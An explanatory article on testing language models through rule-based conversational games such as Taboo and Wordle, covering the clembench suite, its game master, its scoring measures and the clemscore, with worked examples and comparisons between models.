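# Testing language models by having them play conversational games

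## What a dialogue game test is and where the idea came from

A dialogue game test measures what a language model can do by having it play a short conversational game under fixed rules. A language model is a program, such as GPT or Claude, that produces text by predicting one word after another. The model usually plays with a second copy of itself, while an ordinary program passes the messages, enforces the rules and keeps the score. Researchers began running such tests on many models in 2023, alongside question-and-answer benchmarks and user rankings.

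Taboo is a typical game. One player describes a word and the other guesses it, and the describer may not use the word itself or a few related ones. In a round that Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025), in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, reproduce, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B takes both parts. The target is "ugly", and "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive" are off limits. The describing copy offers something "not pleasing to the eye" that often makes a bad impression. The guessing copy, which has only the rules and this clue to go on, answers "eyesore", and the program asks the describer for another clue. In a version of the round written for two human players, the describer then explains that the word has more to do with a quality of a person or thing than with a nuisance, and the partner gets "ugly" on the second try. (A strict referee might have stopped the first clue, since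 "pleasing" is most of "displeasing". The program let it pass.)

Even this small round requires several skills at once. The describer has to understand the rules, know what "ugly" means well enough to paraphrase it, and write a sentence that avoids the forbidden words. The guesser has to interpret a clue and then combine it with the next one.

### The definition

The usual definition comes from *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (2023) by David Schlangen, a computational linguist at the University of Potsdam. He defines a dialogue game as a constructed activity with a clear beginning and end, in which players try to reach a predetermined goal mainly by producing and understanding language.

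Because the activity is constructed, its designer can choose objects, roles and rules that test one ability and leave others alone. Schlangen contrasts this with a household robot that helps its owner assemble furniture. The two would exchange plenty of real language, including fragments like "no, the other one" that make sense only in the moment. But the robot would also need to find box cutters and hand over screwdrivers, so a failure might have nothing to do with language. A clear beginning and end make it possible to count games, and a fixed goal lets a program check whether the players reached it. Since players must reach that goal mainly through language, chess presumably falls outside the definition even when they type their moves.

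The word "game" promises more fun than the definition requires. Booking a train ticket would qualify, as Schlangen notes.

### Three ways of evaluating a model

Most published scores for language models come from *reference-based evaluation*, in which a program compares the model's answers to fixed questions with stored correct ones. One item that Schlangen cites gives a short passage about Barq's root beer, which the Coca-Cola Company bottles, and asks whether it is a Pepsi product. The stored answer is no. Tests like this give close control over the subject matter, and anyone can rerun them. But their items are unconnected, so nothing the model writes in one answer changes what it faces next, whereas almost everything said in a conversation affects what follows.

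In *preference-based evaluation*, users write the prompts and judge the answers. On LM Arena, the best-known site of this kind, people type whatever they like, see answers from several models side by side and pick the one they prefer. The requests are real and the exchange can run over several turns, but what gets tested depends on who visits the site and what they ask, and nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

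Dialogue games are controlled like the first method and interactive like the second. They also need no stored answers, because a program can check whether the guesser said "ugly" without comparing the clues to a sample description of ugliness. Schlangen and colleagues compare the methods below. Leakage means that test items end up in a model's training data, and saturation means that the best models score close to the maximum.

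| | Reference-based | Preference-based | Dialogue games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the task | yes | no | yes |
| Replicable | yes | no | yes |
| Number of turns | one | one or more | one or more |
| Matching text and image versions | no | no | yes |
| Cost of running the test | fixed | open-ended | fixed |
| Danger of leakage | high | very low | low |
| Cost of adding instances | high | open-ended | very low |
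| Cost of adding tasks | high | no control | low |
| Danger of saturation | high | low | low |

The people who made this comparison also maintain clembench, one of the first suites of dialogue games for language models, and their choice of rows slightly favours their method. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that user rankings come closer to how people use models, but the table has no row for that. The games are "replicable" in that anyone can rerun them with the same prompts, but a model that samples its words at random may make different moves the second time.

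The claim that these tests are easy to extend has held up best. A *game* (Taboo) is separate from its *instances* (Taboo with "ugly" and three forbidden words), so designers can produce new instances from word lists or by program. A simple new game takes two or three hours to write. In the largest demonstration so far, *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) extended 14 games to 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the EU. They needed translated prompts, feedback messages and rules for reading the answers, plus word lists for four of the games, but they didn't have to write any reference answers. One language model translated the material, another checked it, and native speakers then inspected the translations for six of the languages.

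The table is out of date on saturation. In *clembench*, Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) presented the first version of the suite and described its scores as far from saturated, even on simple games. In August 2026 Hakimov and colleagues reported an English clemscore of 91.8 for GPT-5.4 and 84.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. (The clemscore runs from 0 to 100 and combines how often a model completes its games with how well it plays them.) The best model with downloadable weights, Nemotron-3-Ultra, reached 68.2 in English, so the games still separate most models. The top models have little room left to improve their scores, at least in English and with the present instances.

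### From language games to text adventures

Schlangen chose the name as a reference to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) against the idea that words work by standing for objects. One of his examples, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a builder and an assistant who get by with four words: block, pillar, slab and beam. Wittgenstein called such a mixture of talk and action a "language-game" to emphasise that speaking is part of an activity. The test designers took from this the idea that people show understanding through what they do with words, but they did not adopt his method. Wittgenstein refused to define a language-game and doubted that all of them share any one feature, whereas a test needs a definition and a goal that a program can recognise.

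David Lewis, another philosopher, described a game closer to these tests. In the signalling game of his *Convention* (1969), one player knows a fact that the other does not, and sends a signal. The second player acts on it, and both do well only if the action fits the fact. The signals mean nothing at the start, so the players have to settle on a shared use. *David Lewis in the lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) found that small groups in the laboratory soon developed their own conventions. One of the first clembench games is explicitly a Lewis game. Player A sees three small grids of characters and has to get player B, who sees the same grids in a possibly different order, to pick the right one. Lewis wanted to know how meaning gets started, but these players already share English, so the game tests how well a model uses existing meanings.

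The first computer program that fits Schlangen's definition is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT about half a century before the definition was written. SHRDLU held typed conversations about a handful of toy objects and a simple simulated robot with one hand and one eye. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes how it carried out commands, answered questions about the scene and its own earlier actions, and asked for clarification when it could not interpret a sentence. SHRDLU impressed people a great deal, but the philosopher John Haugeland and others later objected that its world left out everything that makes understanding hard.

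TextWorld brought the idea into machine learning. It generates text adventures in the style of *Zork* (1980), in which the player types commands such as "open mailbox". Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) treated such a game as a partially observable decision process. The game has a true state $s_t$, which covers every room, key and locked chest, but the player sees only a text description $o_t$ of part of it. The player replies with a command that moves the game to a new state and may earn a reward. Because the software builds each world from logical rules, it always has access to the true state and can reward progress exactly, and an experimenter can set the number of rooms or the length of the quest. Today's game tests still rely on both properties. However, TextWorld had no second player to talk to and offered only one genre of game. Côté, Kádár and colleagues also expected researchers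 to train an agent on these games by trial and error, and they judged *Zork* itself beyond the learning algorithms they had.

### Why a text predictor might play at all

It is not obvious that a program built to predict text should be good at pursuing a goal. Formally, a language model is a probability distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$ over the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far. Its original training rewards only good predictions. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the most often cited argument for expecting more than prediction.

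Andreas begins with where text comes from. A writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ that suits them, and produces an utterance $U$ that carries the intention out:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

The model is given only $U$, but inferring what sort of writer produced the beginning of a document helps it predict the rest. Andreas therefore claims that language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these representations then guide what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions guide speech.

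To show how this could happen, he invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each of the 10,000 articles had one author, who was not named. Andreas trained a small neural network on the articles. A simple linear classifier could identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at an article's fifth token. When he started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to write an article as one kind of author would, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

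A toy encyclopedia proves little about real text, so Andreas adds cases from other people's work. In one, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it any star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, with 92% accuracy on film reviews. Setting that unit's value by hand changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

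Andreas says that a language model as a whole has no settled beliefs or goals, but that it can act like a particular agent when the context calls for one. A game prompt provides roughly this kind of context. Chalamalasetti and colleagues combined the two lines of thought in 2023. They reasoned that if language models can approximate agents, then games designed to test agents should measure how good the approximation is.

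The step is reasonable, but it leaves a gap, because Andreas's best evidence came from examining and changing networks' internal states, while a game records only moves. A model that wins at Taboo has shown goal-directed behaviour, in the sense that its moves brought the goal closer, but the win doesn't show whether anything inside the model represents the goal. Schlangen suggested examining models' internal states as a further check on what a game tests.

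### What changed in 2023

Two programs that know no English will not learn it by playing Taboo with each other, so the game needs a competent speaker from the start. For most of the history above, nobody could supply one. By 2023, general models had already learned the language and would take on a role described in a prompt. A person can learn the rules of a game one day and decide to play it on another, but a language model gets both the rules and the request for a first move in the prompt. The same model can then play Taboo, describe a grid or fill in a travel form without training in between. Older models had trouble following the instructions, and this is where Chalamalasetti and colleagues saw the clearest difference between GPT-3 and its successors.

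Several groups built on this within about a year. The clembench code appeared in June 2023, and the project has kept a public leaderboard since that year. In August 2023, Dan Qiao and colleagues released GameEval, which also evaluates models on conversational games. GTBench, by Jinhao Duan and colleagues, followed in February 2024 and draws on game theory to test strategic reasoning. TextArena, by Leon Guertler and colleagues, dates from September 2024 and offers a range of text-based games in English. Many such projects were used for one paper and then stopped. Of 17 frameworks that Schlangen and colleagues listed in 2025, only six had any code changes in the previous three months, and work on GameEval's code had ended three weeks after it began.

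These projects use different games to test similar abilities. One is instruction following, including small details such as starting every clue with the word "CLUE:". Another is language understanding, such as recognising a grid from the remark that it looks like a T. The last is pursuing a goal strategically over several turns, for instance by asking the question that rules out the most possibilities, or by giving up one item in a negotiation to keep another. According to clembench's *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents*, the overall score indicates how well a model follows fine-grained instructions and how well it simulates goal-directed conversation. No game completely isolates one of these abilities; for example, a model that ignores the required format never gets to show its strategy.

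### Self-play and cross-play

In *self-play*, copies of one model fill every role. The program prompts each copy separately, so the guesser in Taboo cannot see the target word in the describer's instructions. Self-play is standard in clembench. It needs no human players and produces one score per model without anyone having to choose a partner.

However, that score measures the two players together. A round of Taboo may fail because the clue was poor or because the guesser missed a good one, and the clembench measures usually don't distinguish between the two. If both players are copies of the same model, they also learned English from the same data, so a clue that works between them might puzzle anyone else.

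*Cross-play* puts different models into the roles of one game. An experimenter can keep the same guesser and change the describer, or the reverse, to find out which player is causing the failures. In games with winners and losers, cross-play also compares two models directly. But every result then depends on the choice of partner, and the number of pairings grows with roughly the square of the number of models. A human can also take one of the roles. Schlangen considered play with people the most informative kind of evaluation, since it can also capture what the conversation was like for the person in it.

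## How a model is made to play and how its play is scored

A language model takes in text and returns text. The program that runs the game, called the *game master*, provides the model with a partner, turns and a way to lose. Chalamalasetti and colleagues built the game master to constrain the model and keep it on the game, whereas developers often add software around a model to give it new abilities.

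### One round of Taboo, step by step

Llama-3.1-405B's round with the target word "ugly" comes from the public transcripts of clembench version 2.0. The game master starts from a *prompt template*, a fixed text with gaps. The describer's template explains the game and has gaps for the target word, the forbidden words and the number of tries. The game master fills them with "ugly", its three forbidden words and the number three, then sends the prompt to one copy of the model.

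Schlangen and colleagues print a short prompt with this round. The full template, which they reproduce with another round, dates from 2023 and contains a few more rules. A describer loses by using a forbidden word, part of one, or an inflected form of one. Both players win if the guesser finds the target within three tries. The last line is a request for short descriptions and mentions time pressure.

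Every description must also start with "CLUE:". A model may well greet its partner or comment on the rules before it makes a move, and a simple program cannot separate these remarks from the clue unless something marks where the clue begins. The *parsing rules* define which answers count as well formed and which part of an answer is the move.

The game master checks that Llama's first clue has the right prefix, then searches the description for forbidden words. The clue passes both checks. Both checks match text without evaluating its meaning, so a useless clue would also pass.

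The game master now sends the second copy of the model its first message, which contains the guesser's instructions and, at the end, the clue. The guesser has to answer with "GUESS:" and one word. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, stress that the players never communicate directly, since every message goes through the game master. One round of Taboo therefore consists of two separate conversations, each between the game master and one copy of the model.

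The game master compares the guess, "Eyesore", with the target, finds no match, and sends the guess to the describer with a request for another clue. The describer's conversation now includes its first clue and its partner's guess, so the model can use both when it writes the second clue.

The printed excerpt stops there, but a round that Llama-3.3-70B played with the target "winter" shows a normal ending. The describer mentions the time of year with the shortest days, the guesser answers "Winter" on the first try, and the game master ends the game. The transcript also contains the game master's notes to itself, such as "continue" after a valid move and "end game" when the round is over. The scoring program later works from this record, without further input from either player.

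Some rounds end without a win or a loss because the game master aborts them. In an example from Chalamalasetti and colleagues, this happens when the describer leaves out "CLUE:". In some games, the player first gets a *reprompt*, which is a chance to replace an invalid move. In a version of Wordle with clues, GPT-4 responded to the clue "display" with "screen", which has six letters. The game master replied that the word needed exactly five and asked GPT-4 to try again, and GPT-4 offered "panel". (The request for another clue after "eyesore" is an ordinary turn, because "eyesore" was a valid guess.) If the player still makes no valid move after repeated reprompts, the game master aborts the round.

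The designers knew that strict parsing would reject answers that differ only slightly from the required form, but they preferred it to a game master that would have to interpret what a player meant. The prompt template also does not quite match the 2023 scoring rules. In the template, a describer who uses a forbidden word "loses", but the scoring rules count any breach of the game's rules as an abort, which affects the final score differently.

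### Game, realisation, instance, experiment, episode

"Taboo" can mean several things in this kind of work, and Chalamalasetti and colleagues have a term for each.

| Term | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Game | The activity and its goal | Taboo |
| Realisation | The prompt templates and the game master's rules | The English Taboo prompts with "CLUE:" and "GUESS:", and the program that checks them |
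| Instance | One concrete goal and its settings | "Ugly", three forbidden words, three tries |
| Experiment | The players who go through a set of instances | Llama-3.1-405B in both roles on a set of rarer words |
| Episode | One play of one instance | The round with "eyesore" |

The vocabulary has shifted a little. Schlangen and colleagues call the realisation an "instantiation" and use "experiment" for the set of instances alone.

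A Taboo score applies only to the particular prompts and parsing rules used, which is easy to forget when reading a result. Bhavsar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Parameters Does it Take to Change a Light Bulb?*, print a different Taboo prompt, which asks for "DESCRIPTION:" and a single paragraph of text and does not mention time pressure. People would recognise both prompts as Taboo, but a model could do better with one than with the other.

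Researchers can choose instances to answer a particular question. For the first version, Chalamalasetti and colleagues took words from a frequency list based on web text, removed words occurring fewer than five times per million, and sorted the rest into three groups by frequency. They drew 20 target words from each group and took the forbidden words from the Merriam-Webster thesaurus. Comparing the groups shows whether rare words are harder for a model to describe or guess.

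An experiment also has to fix how the model is run, because this can change its score. Bhavsar and colleagues ran Llama-3-70B through three commercial providers and a local installation and got clemscores from 34.3 to 39.3. The smaller Llama-3-8B ranged from 17.8 to 21.7. The provider with the highest score for the large model had the lowest for the small one, so no route was best for both. Bhavsar and colleagues suspect hidden differences in how the providers sample words. Compressing the model's weights to save memory can also change the score. Llama-3-8B scored 20.0 uncompressed, 20.5 with 8 bits per weight and 11.8 with 4 bits. A gap of two or three points between two models may therefore come from how they were hosted.

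### The game as a decision problem

Bhavsar and colleagues describe the player's task as a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step under uncertainty. It has four parts, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R)$:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of *states* the game can be in. After "eyesore", the state includes the target, the forbidden words, the clue already given, the wrong guess and the two tries that remain.
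- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of *actions*. For a language model these are strings of tokens up to some maximum length, $\mathcal{A} \subseteq V^{\max}$, where $V$ is the model's vocabulary.
- $P: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{S})$ is the *transition function*. It gives the probability of each next state after an action. ($\Delta(\mathcal{S})$ stands for the probability distributions over states.)
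- $R: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathbb{R}$ is the *reward function*, which assigns a number to taking an action in a state.

A program that learns a game by trial and error can estimate $P$ and $R$ from thousands of rounds, but a model in a dialogue game test has only its prompt. Bhavsar and colleagues divide this prompt into $\mathcal{G}_g$, which explains the goal and the possible moves, and $\mathcal{G}_f$, which specifies the format of the answer. The whole prompt, with the target and forbidden words filled in, is called $\mathcal{G}_x$.

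The model has to get everything else from this text. From $\mathcal{G}_f$ it must work out which strings count as actions at all. From $\mathcal{G}_g$ it must work out how moves change the game, what counts as success, and a *policy* $\pi: \mathcal{S} \to \mathcal{A}$ that picks a good move in each state. It also needs a way to read the current state off the conversation $C$. If $\sigma$ stands for that reading, each move amounts to

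$$s = \sigma(\mathcal{G}_x, C), \qquad a = \pi(s).$$

Bhavsar and colleagues call this "a tall order", and they have a point. But the formulas describe what competent play requires, and a model need not contain separate parts that correspond to $\sigma$ and $\pi$.

The describer's transition function includes the guesser. Whether a clue for "ugly" leads to a win depends on who is guessing, so a good describer needs some expectation of how the guesser will interpret a word. The guesser cannot see the full state in its conversation, because the state includes the target word and the guesser has only clues to it. A partially observable process, like the one Côté and colleagues used for text adventures, would fit the guesser better than the simpler formulation.

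Under the rules in the full Taboo template, the players win if the guesser finds the word within three tries. Those rules treat a win on the third try the same as a win on the first, and the line about time pressure is only an instruction to be brief. The benchmark, however, gives 100 points for a first-try win and 33 for a third-try win. A describer that starts with a broad clue and narrows it down later may be playing sensibly by the rules it received and still lose two thirds of the points.

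The formulation helps to explain why clembench reports two numbers for each game. Bhavsar and colleagues connect the percentage played with the restriction to valid actions, and the quality score with the reading of the state.

### The two basic measures

The *percentage played* of a game is the share of its episodes that the game master did not abort. If a model plays $n_i$ episodes of game $i$ and $a_i$ of them end in an abort, then

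$$\%p_i = 100 \cdot \frac{n_i - a_i}{n_i}.$$

A lost round counts as played, since the players followed the rules and merely failed to reach the goal.

The *quality score* $q_i$ is the average result over the episodes that remain. In Taboo, an episode in which the guesser finds the word on try $n$ scores

$$q = \frac{100}{n} \quad \text{for } n \le 3,$$

and a round without a correct guess scores 0. So the possible results are 100, 50, 33.3 and 0, and an aborted episode has no quality score at all. If Llama's partner had found "ugly" on the second try, the round would have scored 50.

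Needing a second clue lowers the score by 50 points, but needing a third lowers it by only 17 more. An average of 50 could come from a pair that always succeeds on the second try, or from one that succeeds on the first try with half the words and never with the others. For comparison, Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024), in *clembench2024*, played 10 to 15 episodes of each game themselves and averaged 80.5 in Taboo, which is about what three first-try wins for every two second-try wins would give. They knew the game well, so an average person might do worse.

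Other games have their own formulas, but all scores range from 0 to 100 so that clembench can average them. The same score can still mean different things in different games. A 50 in Taboo may mean the model consistently wins on its second try, while in a game with one right-or-wrong choice per episode it means the model fails half the time.

The quality score ignores aborted episodes, so it can be misleading on its own. In the 2023 results, the open model Falcon-40B completed only two episodes, one of Wordle with a clue and one of Wordle with a clue and a critic. It scored 50 and 100 on them, for an average quality of 75, which is higher than GPT-4's 62.

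### The clemscore, worked through

The *clemscore* deals with cases like Falcon by multiplying the two measures. For $N$ games,

$$\text{clemscore} = \frac{1}{100} \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \%p_i\right)\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\right).$$

Falcon's average percentage played was about 0.95, so its clemscore came to 0.71.

The first version of clembench had seven entries: Taboo, three variants of Wordle, a game in which one player dictates a grid of characters to the other (drawing), the game of picking out a grid from a description (reference), and a form-filling dialogue in which the model has to keep track of what its partner already knows (private/shared). Chalamalasetti and colleagues report these results for three of the models, each playing with itself:

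| | GPT-4 played | GPT-4 quality | GPT-3.5 played | GPT-3.5 quality | Claude 1.3 played | Claude 1.3 quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 94.92 | 76.19 | 69.49 | 71.95 | 76.92 | 68.75 |
| Wordle | 100 | 3.67 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Wordle with clue | 100 | 49.67 | 93.33 | 28.57 | 100 | 30.56 |
| Wordle with clue and critic | 100 | 49.11 | 76.67 | 13.19 | 46.43 | 30.77 |
| Drawing | 77.50 | 89.06 | 97.50 | 60.28 | 0 | none |
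| Reference | 100 | 75.00 | 100 | 55.00 | 100 | 82.50 |
| Private/shared | 100 | 90.79 | 64.00 | 72.83 | 100 | 84.87 |
| Mean | 96.06 | 61.93 | 85.86 | 43.12 | 74.76 | 49.58 |
| Clemscore | | 59.5 | | 37.0 | | 37.1 |

For GPT-4, the seven percentages add up to 672.42 and average 96.06. The seven quality scores add up to 433.49 and average 61.93. The product is

$$\frac{96.06 \times 61.93}{100} \approx 59.5.$$

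(The running text of the paper gives 60.59 as the best average quality, which does not follow from the results for the individual games.)

GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 have nearly the same clemscore, although GPT-3.5 completed more of its episodes and played them worse. In a more extreme case, a model that completed 90% of its episodes with a quality score of 40 would get a clemscore of 36, and so would one that completed 40% with a quality score of 90. A developer building a model into other software would probably treat these two very differently, since the second fails to produce a usable answer most of the time.

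The tie between GPT-3.5 and Claude also depends on how the averages treat a missing value. Claude completed no drawing episode and therefore has no quality score for that game. Its published clemscore can be reproduced only by averaging quality over the other six games. With a zero for drawing, the clemscore would have been 31.8. Leaving the game out is defensible, because the failure already lowers Claude's percentage played. However, a model's score can then drop less if it completes no episodes of a game than if it completes them badly.

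Multiplying two averages also removes the connection between them. An alternative would be to multiply the measures within each game first and average the products afterwards, which has the same effect as giving every aborted episode a quality of zero. When every game has a quality score, and $p_i$ is the share of episodes played as a fraction of one, the two methods differ by the covariance of the measures:

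$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, q_i = \bar{p}\,\bar{q} + \operatorname{cov}(p, q).$$

GPT-4's aborts occurred mainly in drawing, a game it otherwise played very well, so the covariance is negative and the alternative gives 58.5 instead of 59.5. The change matters more for the other two models because it would break their tie, with Claude at 37.9 and GPT-3.5 at 35.3. Neither method is obviously right, but a difference of a point or two shouldn't decide which model people consider better.

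The choice of games also affects how the score is weighted. Each entry counts equally, so Wordle's three variants made up three sevenths of the 2023 score. If they had counted as one game, GPT-4's clemscore would have been about 69. The 14 games that Hakimov and colleagues used in 2026 are more varied, though three are versions of the same map-exploration game.

A clemscore sets a lower limit for both the percentage of episodes completed and their average quality, because neither measure can exceed 100. GPT-5.4's English score of 91.8 in 2026 means that it completed at least 91.8% of its episodes, averaged over the games, with an average quality of at least 91.8. Lower scores are more ambiguous, since a model that scores 37 could have completed anywhere from 37% to 100% of its episodes.

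For weak models, the breakdown is therefore more informative than the score. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-2B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware, completed 28.57% of its episodes with a quality of 41.70, for a clemscore of 11.91. Raising the percentage played by ten points would add 4.2 to this score, while raising quality by ten points would add 2.9. This calculation assumes that quality stays the same when the model completes more episodes, which may be optimistic if it tends to break the rules in the harder ones.

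### A score for two players

In a two-player game, all of these numbers describe a pair. Chalamalasetti and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 together, in both role orders. Their Taboo results cover 59 instances per pair:

| Describer | Guesser | Completed | Won | Percentage played | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 56 | 48 | 94.92 | 76.19 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 39 | 37 | 66.10 | 93.59 |
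| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 41 | 30 | 69.49 | 71.95 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 41 | 29 | 69.49 | 62.60 |

With GPT-3.5 as the guesser, changing the describer from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the number of wins from 30 to 37. A better guesser made no difference when GPT-3.5 was the describer. The wins support the conclusion by Chalamalasetti and colleagues that GPT-4 is the better describer.

GPT-4 has a higher quality score with GPT-3.5 as its partner (93.59) than with itself, but the mixed pair completed 17 fewer rounds and won 11 fewer. If the aborted rounds were harder on average, leaving them out would have raised the mixed pair's quality score. That would explain the higher score even if GPT-3.5 is not especially good at guessing.

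It is less clear which player caused the aborts. Chalamalasetti and colleagues attribute them to GPT-3.5, because all three pairs that included it completed about the same share of rounds. Consistent with this, GPT-4 paired with itself had only three aborts. But when GPT-3.5 was the describer, there were 18 aborts whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was guessing, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had little trouble with the guesser's format. When GPT-4 was the describer and GPT-3.5 the guesser, there were 20. It is unclear why GPT-3.5 would follow the format after its own clues but break it after GPT-4's. The percentage played does not show which player made the invalid move, and that information would have settled the matter.

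When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 play together, the published clemscore is 55.6 with GPT-4 in the first role and 42.4 with GPT-3.5 in it. These scores cover only four games (Taboo, Wordle with a critic, drawing and reference), so they shouldn't be compared with the seven-game scores of 59.5 for GPT-4 and 37.0 for GPT-3.5. On the same four games, GPT-4 scores 67.4 when paired with itself and GPT-3.5 scores 43.0. Replacing one of the two GPT-3.5 players with GPT-4 therefore raised the score by almost 13 points in the first role but did not raise it in the second. The first player probably has the harder job, since it gives the clues or instructions in three of these games and makes the guesses in Wordle.

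Even with newer models, a player's score still depends on its partner. *Don't Say It!* (2026) reports a test in which different describers wrote clues for the same ten Taboo cards and two small models guessed. Google's gemma-3-4b named the target within its first ten guesses for 25% of the cards with clues from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and for 30% with clues from Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did not get above 20% with any describer's clues. Ten cards are too few to rank the describers. The low scores were at least partly due to the guessers, but anyone who saw only these results might think that two of the strongest models of their time were poor at describing words.

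### The software, its versions and what a run costs

The clembench project's code has two parts. *Clemcore* is the general software that connects to models, runs the game masters, stores the transcripts and calculates the scores. *Clembench* is the collection of games, with a fixed set of instances for each version of the benchmark. A user who has trained a new model describes it in a short file, starts the run with one command and calculates the scores with two more. The project's *clemcore* page lists 26 games, of which 14 belong to benchmark version 2.0, and 215 models that the software can already connect to. A person can also play in place of a model, using a web browser and a chat server named slurk, and the game master handles the person's answers as it would a model's.

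The first version, in 2023, was small. Chalamalasetti and colleagues report 250 instances, 30 of them for Taboo, although their Taboo results cover up to 59. A run took more than 600 minutes on average, mainly because the commercial services responded slowly, and cost about $50 in fees.

By 2025, version 2.0 had 14 text games with 817 instances. Schlangen and colleagues needed about 360 minutes to test a 70-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia A100 graphics processors. A separate set of five games with images had 560 instances, and testing a 40-billion-parameter model on it took about 350 minutes with one A100. Momentè and colleagues found transcripts of 17 text games in the public results of versions 1.6, 2.0 and 3.0.

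In 2026, Hakimov and colleagues used a smaller set of 400 episodes per model in each language, spread over 14 games. Chinese had only 380 because Wordle needs five-letter words. Across nine models and 30 languages, the total was roughly 108,000 episodes. They limited most answers to 500 tokens per turn but allowed 2,000 in two games with longer turns. The cost varied by language as well as by model, and the median language other than English cost 31% more to run than English.

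These changes make scores from different versions hard to compare. Between late 2023 and May 2024, Beyer and colleagues replaced the instances and corrected some of the parsing and scoring rules. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 scored 60.9 in November and 51.1 after the changes, while openchat-3.5, an open model, rose from 19.7 to 23.6. The order of the models was more stable. Among the 19 models in both runs, about 85% of pairs kept their order (a Kendall's tau of 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

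The difference between GPT-4's 59.5 in 2023 and GPT-5.4's 91.8 in 2026 therefore can't be read as progress, because the two runs used the same formula but different games, instances and settings. The 2023 run set the temperature to 0, so that a model always chose its most probable next word, while the 2026 run set it to 1, which leaves room for chance. A somewhat fairer comparison uses only Wordle, Taboo, drawing and reference. GPT-4's average quality on these four games was 61.0 in 2023, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 82.2 in version 2.0, again with different instances.

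Small sets of instances also add noise. The LM Playschool Challenge, a competition in training small models on these games, uses clembench for scoring. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) describes a development run with only 67 episodes over 14 games. With fewer than five episodes per game, a single extra abort typically lowers the average percentage played by 1.5 points. Perhaps for this reason, the final evaluation is much larger, with 502 public episodes, 1,272 closed ones from the same games and 360 closed ones from kinds of games that the competitors have not seen. Keeping episodes closed also prevents anyone from training on them. The score of the untrained starting model, Qwen3.5-2B, also varied between runs, from 13.05 in the organisers' run to 11.91 when one team tested it on its own machine.

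## What invalid moves show about instruction following

A round of Taboo can fail because the clues were bad, or because the describer left out "CLUE:" and the game master stopped the round. Only the second kind of failure lowers the percentage played. Of the measures in these tests, this percentage comes closest to measuring instruction following alone, since the prompt sets the form of a move and leaves the content to the player.

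The two measures differed widely in some results from 2023. GPT-3.5 and Luminous, a commercial model from the German company Aleph Alpha, both completed every episode of plain Wordle without ever finding the word. Chalamalasetti and colleagues note that their prompts leave strategy to the player. For example, repeating a failed guess is pointless but breaks no rule.

Training can also raise one measure without raising the other, which suggests that they don't measure the same skill. In *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, Huq and Madhyastha first trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B on complete, successful games, which raised its percentage played from 28.57 to 85.60 and its quality score from 41.70 to 53.46. They then trained it on single moves taken from successful games. Quality rose by another ten points, while the percentage played fell by about two.

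### The instructions that get tested

Most invalid moves break one of four kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | Example of a game | Example of an invalid move |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Private/shared | The wrong tag in front of an answer |
| Forbidden words | Taboo | "Displeasing" in a clue for "ugly" |
| Word length | Wordle | "Screen" as a five-letter word |
| One move per turn | Drawing | Several drawing instructions in one message |

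Only the format rule comes close to testing instruction following alone. To follow the word-length rule, a model also has to know how the word is spelled. When GPT-4 guessed "screen", it explained that the word has five letters, so it had evidently understood the rule but miscounted. The ban on certain words conflicts with the describer's goal, because the forbidden words are often the best clues. A describer that wants its partner to guess "ugly" has good reason to say "unattractive", whereas writing "CLUE:" doesn't make its clue any worse.

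The length of a game matters as well. Suppose that each move is valid with probability $v$, whatever happened before. An episode of $T$ moves then reaches its end with probability

$$P(\text{completed}) = v^T.$$

If each move is valid with probability $v = 0.9$, independently of the others, the players complete 81% of the Taboo rounds that need one clue and one guess, but only 53% of those that need three of each. Real errors aren't independent, and in some games a reprompt lets a player correct an invalid move. Still, good players tend to finish sooner, which gives them fewer chances to break a rule, so the percentage played depends a little on skill.

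### Taboo and drawing in 2023

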